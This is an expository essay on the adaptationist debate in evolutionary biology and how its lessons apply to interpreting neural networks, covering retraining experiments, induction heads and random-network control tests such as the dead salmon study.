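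Sometimes several solutions are equally good. The West Indian land snail *Cerion* tends to have a white, thick, squat shell on windy, rocky coasts, for ordinary adaptive reasons. It has at least two ways of growing a white shell, two of growing a thick one and three of growing a squat one, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection can explain why the coastal shells are squat, but probably not why one island has one combination and the next island another. That difference may depend only on which change happened first.

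Finally, an organism may put an existing by-product to use, as the mosaicists did with the spandrels. Many molluscs have a pattern of slanting lines on or in the shell, often hidden because the animal lives buried or a thick outer layer covers the colours. In one flattened clam, part of this pattern forms translucent windows, and algae living inside the clam grow under them. Someone who studied only that clam would probably conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light.

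### The replies

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1983) called the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations "fully justified" and agreed that selection acts on whole individuals. But he thought few living biologists held the crude view Gould and Lewontin described, and he blamed the faults on careless work rather than on looking for functions.

Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive explanation when the first fails. Scientists in every field do this. Students of bird migration tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody accused them of dogmatism. The search for functions has also long been successful. William Harvey's question about why veins have valves helped lead to the discovery of blood circulation, and without such questions, Mayr says, we would probably still not know what the thymus or the pituitary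 does. Even traits that seem maladaptive can turn out to be adaptive. Large albatrosses raise one chick every second year and do not breed until they are six to eight years old. Selection can favor this because only the most experienced birds breed successfully in the stormy seas where they live.

This is a strong defence of asking about functions but a weaker one of the bluebird papers. Each hypothesis about migration could fail a test, since a bird that keeps its course under thick cloud isn't steering by the sun. Gould and Lewontin complained about sequences of stories, none of which had to pass such a test.

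Mayr also argued that biologists have to try selection first. He reasoned that they can show that selection would favour a trait but can probably never prove that chance produced it, so they should accept chance only after every adaptive explanation has failed. This argument now looks weak. Lloyd (2015), in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, notes that in the year of Mayr's reply Martin Kreitman introduced a way to test statistically between selection and drift using DNA sequences. Showing that selection would favour a trait today also doesn't show that it produced the trait. And a by-product of growth is hardly a matter of chance, because it has a definite cause that biologists can look for directly.

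In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputes the architectural example. He points out that the surfaces in St Mark's are properly called pendentives, and that builders had other ways to fill the corner under a dome, such as small arches called squinches. The builders of St Mark's wanted a showcase for mosaics, and the smooth pendentives provided one. So on Dennett's account the pendentives, biology's most famous example of a non-adaptation, are adaptations because they were chosen for a purpose. If "spandrel" instead means whatever goes in that corner, then spandrels are inevitable, but only in the sense that a designer has to put something there.

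Dennett later amended this in *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996), accepting the engineer Robert Mark's correction that he had underestimated the forces involved and that pendentives also help to hold up the dome. He thought this made them an even worse example of a by-product. Gould defended the example in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997), replying that he and Lewontin had been talking about the number of the spaces and their roughly triangular shape, both of which follow from the decision to put a dome on arches.

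The dispute over Venetian architecture matters little to biology, and Dennett's more important argument is about design in general. Even a perfectly designed factory would produce wastepaper, which has no purpose although the system for recycling it does. Someone who believed that selection always finds the best design would therefore still expect organisms to be full of by-products, and Dennett says nobody has ever seriously claimed that every property of every organism is an adaptation. It is still never a mistake to ask why a feature is there, even if there turns out to be no reason. Gould and Lewontin had partly anticipated this reply. They granted that their colleagues accepted alternatives to adaptation in principle, but complained that these were seldom considered in practice.

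John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker defended a more exact kind of adaptive reasoning, the optimality model. The biologist states what options the animal has, what selection should favor and what limits apply, then calculates the best option and compares it with what animals do. This comparison tests the biologist's stated assumptions. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) reports that Maynard Smith denied that the method requires selection to produce the optimum. He conceded, however, that it would be useless if organisms were not on the whole well adapted.

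An optimality model makes numerical predictions that can turn out wrong, so it is a much better test of an adaptive explanation than asking whether the explanation is "consistent with evolutionary theory". But when a prediction fails, the biologist still has to choose which assumption to give up. She can revise the assumed constraints after every failure and keep assuming that selection optimized the trait. The model protects her against a just-so story only if she tests each revised version on data that did not prompt the revision.

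### Three kinds of adaptationism, and the question that starts the search

Some of the quarrel arose because people were defending different claims. Godfrey-Smith separates three.

| Kind | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is powerful and faces few constraints, so one can largely predict evolution from selection alone | Measurements across many traits and species |
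| Explanatory | The apparent design of organisms is biology's central problem, and selection is the answer to it | Partly a philosophical argument about which problems matter |
| Methodological | Looking for adaptation and good design is the best way to study organisms | A record of good results, or the truth of the empirical claim |

None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. If most change in DNA is due to drift, as Motoo Kimura's neutral theory says, Dawkins can still say that selection produced eyes and wings. Someone could also believe that selection dominates evolution and still insist on ruling out other causes before accepting an adaptive explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* lists Mayr among the biologists who accept the explanatory and methodological views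 but reject the empirical one. This helps explain why he could agree with much of the 1979 paper and still defend the programme it attacked.

Lloyd thinks the methodological view does real damage, even though it only recommends a place to start. The question "What is the function of this trait?" allows answers of the form "its function is F" but not "it has none". Men's nipples make no known contribution to reproduction, and men have them because both sexes share an early course of development. A biologist who asked only what they were for could keep proposing functions indefinitely. Lloyd would instead ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait, or whether it has a function at all. Both questions allow answers that involve ancestry, linked genes, by-products, or several causes acting together.

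Lloyd adds that people who look for functions first have no rule for when to stop, and that they can also stop too soon. Camouflage among leaves seems to explain why ordinary tree frogs and glass frogs are both green, but only glass frogs also match the leaves under infrared light. They reflect it as leaves do, while ordinary frogs absorb it and stand out. Glass frogs live exactly where pit vipers, which hunt by infrared, are found. If nobody had asked why glass frogs produce their green in an unusual way, researchers would have stopped at the first plausible function, with only half the answer. Lloyd admits that her own approach doesn't settle when to stop either.

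Bausman (2022), in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, replies that a starting question need not be the only question. Some ecologists begin by assuming that competition explains which species live together, and others begin with random births and deaths. Both groups can add other causes when their models fit badly. Bausman has a point, and Lloyd also lets researchers examine functions first. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether biologists ever reach the second question. It would help if biologists said beforehand what result would make them move on.

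### A worked case: how many sons should a wasp have?

In most species, mothers do best on average by putting equal effort into sons and daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if sons are rare, each son fathers more young than each daughter bears, and mothers who produce sons have more grandchildren. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out how this reasoning applies to some small parasitic wasps in which several mothers lay their eggs in one patch. The offspring mate there, then the sons die and the mated daughters fly away. Brothers therefore compete with one another for the same few mates, which is called local mate competition, and some of a mother's sons add nothing to her number of grandchildren.

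Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each in a patch, and both produce 50 sons. Each mother passes on her genes through her 50 daughters and her sons' 50 of the 100 matings, for a score of 100. If one mother switches to 25 sons and 75 daughters, the patch contains 75 males and 125 females. Her sons get a third of the matings, about 42, and her score rises to 117, so an equal split is unstable. Once both mothers produce 25 sons, each scores 150, and neither can gain by changing. A mother's score would fall to 133 if she went back to 50 sons, and to 137 if she dropped to 10.

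For n mothers with equal clutches, let s be one mother's share of sons and r the share that all the others produce. Her score per egg is

W = 1 − 2s + ns / (s + (n − 1)r)

At the stable share, no mother gains by a small change, so the slope of W with respect to s is zero when s = r. Solving for r gives

r = (n − 1) / (2n)

The wasps' genetics require a correction. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons, so a son has genes only from his mother. When few mothers share a patch, many matings are between brothers and sisters. Such inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters, because the fathers carry many of the same genes as she does, but it does nothing for her relatedness to her sons. Daughters become a slightly better investment, and the predicted share of sons falls to

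r = (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (n(4n − 1))

| Mothers in the patch | Share of sons, simple formula | Share of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.438 |
| Very many | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The zero for a lone mother means that she should lay just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

Hamilton already knew that some insects produce a surplus of daughters, so his theory accommodated the surplus rather than predicting it. But his formula also predicts how the surplus should shrink as the number of mothers increases. An obvious rival explanation is that a species inherited a fixed, daughter-heavy ratio from its ancestors, in which case the number of mothers should make no difference.

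John Werren tested the idea, in work published in 1980, on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae and whose stubby-winged males mate where they emerge. Lone mothers produced roughly one son in ten offspring. Werren also studied second wasps that laid in a pupa another wasp had already used. If the first wasp has left 100 eggs with 10 sons among them and the second adds only 10 eggs, then by the simple version of the calculation all 10 should be sons, because about 90 unrelated females will be waiting for them. If she adds 100 eggs, only about 22 should be sons. Nobody would have guessed this just from knowing that wasps usually have more daughters. Werren found that, as predicted, second wasps laid mostly sons when their clutches were relatively small, and a smaller share of sons as their clutches grew.

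The predictions were right in direction and roughly right in size, but not exact. Steven Orzack and colleagues later found that genetically different strains of *Nasonia* produced different shares of sons under the same conditions, with some closer to the predicted values than others. An average can match a prediction even when many individuals do not. Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober therefore argue that a trait should be called optimal only if the numbers fit the prediction and individuals do not differ in how well they fit it. Godfrey-Smith is less strict, because selection itself can maintain a stable mixture of types.

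A wasp may also not know how many other mothers have used the patch. Biologists have calculated how the best share changes when mothers have limited information, and these models may explain some of the misfits. But a limit added after a misfit is seen is only an accommodation until it correctly predicts something new, such as what a wasp will do when an experimenter gives her better cues.

The wasps provide good evidence that selection has shaped how mothers adjust their share of sons, but much weaker evidence that it has brought each mother to the exact optimum. A biologist who had stopped at "female-biased ratios reduce competition between brothers" would have been right but unable to distinguish these two claims.

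### Other ways to test an adaptive hypothesis

Few traits have a formula, so biologists more often compare species. In Mayr's best example, unrelated fleas that live on the same kinds of host have independently evolved similar bristles, which match the stiffness and length of the host's hair. The match is so close that a specialist who sees a new species of flea can correctly predict some features of its host. Comparison can also decide between two proposed functions. Males are larger than females in some primate species but not in others, and a study by Timothy Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey supported competition between males as the explanation over the idea that the sexes use different resources.

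Species are not independent pieces of evidence, though. If ten related species all have heavy bristles because one ancestor had them, they count as closer to one piece than ten. Biologists now correct for this with the species' family tree, which also lets them check whether the trait appeared after the condition that supposedly favoured it.

An experiment can separate possible causes that always occur together in nature, as showing the dummy after laying to bluebirds that had never seen it would have done. But an experiment measures only what a trait does now. If a biologist trims a male's ornament and he loses mates, the ornament attracts mates today, but it may still have begun as a by-product.

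Biologists can test for selection by calculating what drift alone would produce and checking whether the data differ from that neutral model. If they do, drift alone is not enough to explain the data, but the result does not show which function the trait served. If they don't, selection may still have acted, but too weakly for the data to reveal it. Godfrey-Smith adds that the competing models should be about equally complex. A model with more adjustable parts will usually fit better whether or not it is true.

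### What the dispute settled

Biologists on both sides came to accept that a plausible function is only the start of an explanation, and that a trait's present use can differ from the reason it arose. According to Dennett, Maynard Smith, whose methods the 1979 paper had criticized, called its effect "considerable, and on the whole welcome". Maynard Smith also cheerfully admitted that he had not stopped telling adaptive stories. Queller (1995) was more critical, arguing that several authors had effectively answered the paper's arguments and that it remained influential because of its rhetoric.

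In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould says his target was the notion that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. He denied trying to show that selection is unimportant, and the dispute did not show this, though some readers outside biology thought it had.

It is still unclear how much of an organism's form is due to selection. Orzack and Sober proposed to answer this by collecting many studies and counting how often a model with selection alone predicts a trait as well as one that includes other causes. After an extensive search, they found four studies that met their standard, two of them Orzack's own. Biologists also disagree about whether limits on growth compete with adaptive explanations or are background conditions that every adaptive explanation assumes.

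Practice has changed less than the arguments might suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists still publish claims that a trait is optimal without naming an alternative, and they rarely say what result would have made them abandon those claims.

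## Parts of a network that may be by-products of training

Interpretability researchers who find a part in a finished network usually assume it is there for something. Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists who made the same assumption about traits. In a network, the assumption has a fairly exact meaning. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a part has a function in the evolutionary sense if training built or kept it because it lowered the loss.

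The "legal language" unit may help the model predict text, since the next word of a contract is easier to predict once the model has identified the text as a contract. But the unit could also be a side effect of learning something else, such as how to continue numbered lists. It could be left over from early training, or it could result from the model's architecture or the random weights it started with. Researchers can tell these origins apart by retraining the network with a change, or by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

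| Why the part exists | What would support this |
|---|---|
| It lowers the loss | Networks trained without it end up with a higher loss, even with time to compensate |
| It accompanies something that lowers the loss | Researchers can stop it from forming while keeping the useful thing, and the loss stays the same |
| It is left over from an early stage | Removing it from an early checkpoint does harm, but removing it from the final network does not |
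| It reflects the architecture or the starting weights | It disappears in an equally good network with another design, is visible before training, or changes with the starting weights |

More than one explanation can be true of the same part. For example, training might favour having some unit for legal text, while the starting weights determine which unit it is.

### Saphra's "interpretability creationism"

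In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra criticized methods that study only the finished model. Europeans thought for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was showing Christian hospitality, and it is hard to see that the bird was tricked without considering how cuckoos evolved. Saphra argues that without a model's history it is similarly "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". Neurons that respond to one thing and attention patterns that follow grammar might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or side effects of training. Altering such a part in the finished model does not fully settle whether the model relies on it, because the alteration puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the model may behave erratically either way.

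Saphra's main example comes from work with Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They trained text classifiers repeatedly on the same data, and the classifiers fell into clusters. Blending the weights of two classifiers from one cluster produced a classifier that still worked well, but blending across clusters produced a much higher loss. The clusters also handled specially designed test sentences differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of possible weights, but one cluster might just have been an earlier stage that slower runs had not yet left.

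The team could not settle this from the final classifiers, so they looked at training checkpoints. Classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported the idea of trapping. Some others moved to the better cluster, so the rival explanation held for those.

Saphra therefore proposes that researchers repeat any analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work because some public model families, such as Pythia, include them. Later work gives another reason to do this. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that a model's important features kept changing after its performance levelled off, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

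Saphra also concedes that some claims, such as that a neuron activates on a certain property, need no evidence from training history. Causal claims, Saphra grants, need interventions. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance, for example, expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to arise on its own. If two things appear at the same checkpoint in a network's training, researchers likewise need to intervene to tell whether one caused the other or something else caused both.

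### Training networks to be less selective

An earlier experiment had already intervened in training. Many units in image networks are class-selective, meaning that they respond much more to one class of image, such as dogs, than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need such units. They scored each unit by comparing its average activation on its favourite class, μ₁, with its average on the rest, μ₂:

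selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit's selectivity score is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The researchers then multiplied the network's average selectivity by a constant and added the result to the loss. Depending on the constant, training either discouraged or encouraged selectivity. If networks need selectivity, discouraging it should lower accuracy. If selectivity is irrelevant, accuracy should stay the same, and if it is harmful, accuracy should rise.

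They trained 20 networks at each setting. In ResNet18, a standard image network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in ordinary networks, and it fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a smaller network on an easier task, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried.

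Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had merely spread over combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need most of the class selectivity they normally learn. It is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful, because the added term might have improved accuracy in some other way. The experiment also provides little evidence about units that detect simpler features, such as curves, which can help in recognizing many classes.

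### Suppressing attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, 2023) describes a similar experiment on BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. If the missing word is "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly". This specialization appeared abruptly during training, as the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterward, the model improved sharply on a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

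The team then trained new models with an extra loss term that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Attention between related words | Loss (lower is better) | Accuracy on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
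| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but their results support only a weaker claim. Models without the pattern kept about 70% of the normal advantage over guessing, which would score 50% on the grammar test. The penalty also discouraged every head from attending to related words for any reason, so it may have done harm by cutting the model off from useful words. Still, attention to related words seems to help with grammar, so it is probably not a mere by-product of training.

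According to the team, briefly suppressing grammatical attention helps because this attention normally competes with another useful strategy and crowds it out. They had predicted the benefit for this reason before trying brief suppression. But the benefit was small and faded with longer training, and they had picked 3,000 steps of suppression because it gave the lowest loss of several durations.

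### What induction heads are for

Since 2025, researchers have combined checkpoints and retraining to study induction heads, which copy from earlier text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appear suddenly, just as a model gets better at using earlier context. They proposed that the heads underlie in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt.

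Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. In fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads hurt in-context learning no more than removing random heads.

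For in-context learning, induction heads therefore seem to be left over from earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that they were a stepping stone to function-vector heads, but also consider that some heads may serve as both. They note that removing induction heads during training would help test the first idea.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to doing this. They trained a billion-parameter model as usual, except that they ignored its errors on words it could have predicted by copying, about 32% of all words. The new model had 1 head with a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in a model trained normally. On tasks whose answer cannot normally be copied, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", the new model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the right answer never appeared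 among the examples, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. As a control, they trained another model while ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen words, and it still copied normally.

So a model can learn these tasks without many induction heads suddenly appearing. It might still need a few weak ones, because some copying remained.

Induction heads do seem to be for copying itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that in models with a built-in copying component, the other layers formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. We would expect this if training normally builds the heads because copying lowers the loss. Olsson's team was probably right that the heads have a function but described it too broadly.

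A more visible structure does not necessarily contribute more to a model's performance. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added repeated snippets to the training data. This made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve in-context learning. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most harm in models trained only on natural text.

### Architecture and starting weights

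Language models usually contain a few massive activations, numbers thousands of times larger than the rest, mostly on the first token of a text. Setting the largest few to zero makes a finished model collapse, but a model with a different design can do the same task without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven billion parameters from scratch and changed how the models rescale activations between layers. In one version, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, and the model predicted text just as well.

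Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations are functional. One theory attributed them to a model using the same channel for its working and its answer. Vemula gave small models a separate channel for the answer, and massive activations formed there too, though they were smaller. This is evidence against that theory but not against an architectural origin in general, since changing the rescaling shrank them in Vemula's models as well. They probably do something useful in the standard architecture that other designs achieve in another way.

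The starting weights can also explain some polysemantic units. Under the superposition hypothesis, features share units because there are too few units to go round, but Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that sharing can also arise by accident when there are units to spare. At the start, each feature happens to be most strongly linked to some unit, and training can strengthen that link. With n features and m units, two given features start on the same unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared starts is

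n(n − 1) / (2m)

With 1,000 features and 10,000 units, about 50 pairs of features would share a unit by chance at the start of training, and some of them stay together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore says that a unit's response to several features is not enough to show what caused it. Retraining from different starting weights would help identify the cause, because accidental pairs should change.

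A part that began in the starting weights can still become important. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed sparse autoencoder features through seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. In each model, about 50 features persisted through most of training, and about a third of those were already weakly active before training began. In the larger model, removing the persistent features together raised the loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for similar features that did not persist as long. The difference in the smaller model was in the same direction but less certain.

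### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Claims about function should be easier to test in networks than in organisms, partly because developers write down the training objective. Researchers therefore don't have to guess what training favoured, as biologists must guess what natural selection favoured in *Tyrannosaurus*. But the loss is one number for the whole network and does not show which parts helped to lower it.

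Researchers can also read and edit every weight, so they can find out what a part of a network does now far more precisely than a biologist can by trimming a bird's ornament. In both cases, though, knowing what a part does now does not reveal how it originated. Edits can also mislead researchers about a part's present use. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a network may seem not to need a unit only because other units duplicate it.

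Researchers can rerun a network's training with one thing changed, which is the most useful difference from biology. Biologists can do something similar with bacteria, but not with extinct animals such as dinosaurs. Rerunning training is the most direct way to test whether a part exists because it lowers the loss, and it produced the clearest results on class selectivity, induction heads and massive activations.

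But retraining is expensive, so most of these experiments used small models, and their results may not hold for larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally in their smallest model but not in the larger ones. A retrained network is also a different network, so even if it works without a "legal language" unit, the original may still use one. Finding out whether a deployed model relies on such a unit requires experiments on that model.

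## Control tests that a false explanation should fail

Retraining a network takes a lot of compute, but researchers can often learn something from a comparison that takes less. They run their whole analysis on a control network that they know lacks the mechanism, and see whether they still get an explanation. For the "legal language" unit, the control could be a network with random weights.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

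The best-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what each person was feeling.

The researchers divided the scanned space into small cubes called voxels and compared each one's signal while the photographs were showing with its signal during rests. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the photographs had no effect. By that standard, 16 of the 8,064 voxels responded to the photographs, and several of them clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity.

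With 8,064 voxels and a threshold of 0.001, noise alone should produce about 8 false alarms. A typical scan, with about 130,000 voxels, would produce about 130. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. When Bennett and colleagues applied two of these corrections, no active voxels remained, even at a much more lenient threshold of 0.25. Many brain researchers at the time did not correct for multiple comparisons.

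### The same mistake with a neural network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper (December 2025, since revised), argues that interpretability has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system with no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

The paper's main example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The team fed it 300 positive or negative sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They searched every layer for activation patterns that correlated with sentiment. They deliberately left the p-values uncorrected and found some below 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and it identified the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

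The correlations are easy to dismiss because they are weak and, according to the paper, probably would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe result is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful", and does so fairly consistently, so a probe can learn which activations go with which kind of review. A correction for chance won't remove this result, because the information really is in the activations. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment, which was already evident from the reviewer's words.

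The paper separates four kinds of failure that people often lump together.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could affect the "legal language" label |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck, or on how many things the researcher tried | The unit's top texts happen to be contracts in this sample |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No short label describes what activates the unit |
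| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Numbered clauses" fits as well as "legal language" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | The unit responds to legal texts, and she claims that the network uses it to recognize them |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and control networks catch many mismatches between measurement and claim. The film-review example combines these two. Neither remedy removes non-identifiability, which the paper regards as the deepest of the four problems.

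### How to run the test

The paper turns the comparison with a random network into a statistical test.

1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the score.
3. Make N control networks and run the same analysis on each of them from the beginning.
4. Count the controls that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

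p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the trained network beats all of 99 controls, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four controls match or beat it, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The numerator and denominator each include an added one because the trained network is counted along with the controls. If it were no different from the controls, each of the 100 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained network would do so about one time in 100. If it beats all of 20 controls, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below 0.05.

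Researchers have to repeat the whole analysis on each control network, including any searching. If a researcher looked through 10,000 units and chose the one with the tidiest list of contracts, she must do the same in each control network. She can then compare her best unit with the best unit from each control, which accounts for the size of her search. Comparing it with an arbitrary control unit would repeat the mistake with the salmon.

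The paper applies the test to three probes, with 100 controls each. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The test measures what the trained layers add, and the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. A word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone, and random layers preserve that information.

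In the third experiment, the probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. For the controls, the team kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer, and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the trained layers did only slightly better. Yet by the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the controls. The model therefore builds up some geographic information in its layers, but the probe gets most of what it uses from the embeddings. A tiny p-value alone would not have shown this, so researchers should also report the size of the difference.

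### Choosing what to randomize

A control can rule out an alternative explanation only if it preserves whatever that explanation depends on. For example, if a network with trained embeddings and otherwise random weights does as well as the full model, the embeddings alone may explain the result.

| Control | What it keeps | What a clear win over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The texts and the architecture | The texts, the architecture and the method of analysis produce the result by themselves |
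| All weights random except the embeddings | Also what training taught about individual tokens | The embeddings are enough to produce the result |
| One layer random | What every other layer learned | The result has nothing to do with what that layer learned |
| A partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | The result was already there at that stage |
| Shuffled answers | The trained network and its inputs | The analysis would fit arbitrary answers equally well |

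Randomizing the whole network is the easiest control to pass. The paper calls it "a low bar", because a trained network differs from a random one in nearly every way. Randomizing one layer is more specific, but it can also make a result disappear merely because the later layers receive input unlike any in training.

Partly trained checkpoints could be the most informative controls. If researchers claim that a circuit performs modular addition, they could apply their method to a checkpoint from before the network learned to do it. If they found the same circuit with the same score, it could hardly be a full explanation of the ability. It might still be part of one, because parts of a mechanism can form before the network's answers improve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such checkpoints but does not test them.

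None of these controls requires training a new network if the developers saved checkpoints. According to the paper, some need only one run of the model, so the computing required is rarely a good reason to omit them.

### Heat maps that ignored the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made control networks well known in interpretability. The study tested heat maps, also called saliency maps, by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. A heat map that explains the network should change along the way, since by the end nothing the network learned is left.

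Randomizing the network changed the maps from some methods, as it should. The simplest method computes a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and its maps changed. So did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized.

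Other methods combined gradients with pixel values. For one test photograph, these maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomized several blocks of layers. But the maps also show whether each pixel counted for or against the network's answer, and these signs lost all relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the randomizing began. Someone who only looked at the maps would probably not have noticed this change.

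Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images but could only guess on new ones. Even so, the team thought an analyst could mistake some of the resulting heat maps for legitimate explanations. They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without a network, and found a striking resemblance.

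*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. When a photograph shows a single object, any map that follows the picture will highlight that object, whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

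The 2018 result still shows that an attractive map of an ordinary photograph can contain almost no information about the network, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation ignores the network on every kind of image. The exchange also suggests that controls should use inputs on which a true explanation and a false one would look different.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on a similar test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features at random, had a language model label them, and tested whether a language model could use each label to recognize the tokens that activate the feature.

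In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and the scores were closest in the larger models. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were often similar too. The label scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a further control, which kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This suggests that the labels for random networks depend on each token having a consistent embedding.

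A little algebra shows how that could happen. Suppose the input to a layer is a combination of a few directions out of many:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

If the layer multiplies this by a matrix W of random weights, the result is

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

Multiplying by the matrix changes the directions but not the amounts f₁, f₂, …, most of which are still zero, so an autoencoder can find features that were already in the text. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser than their input, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

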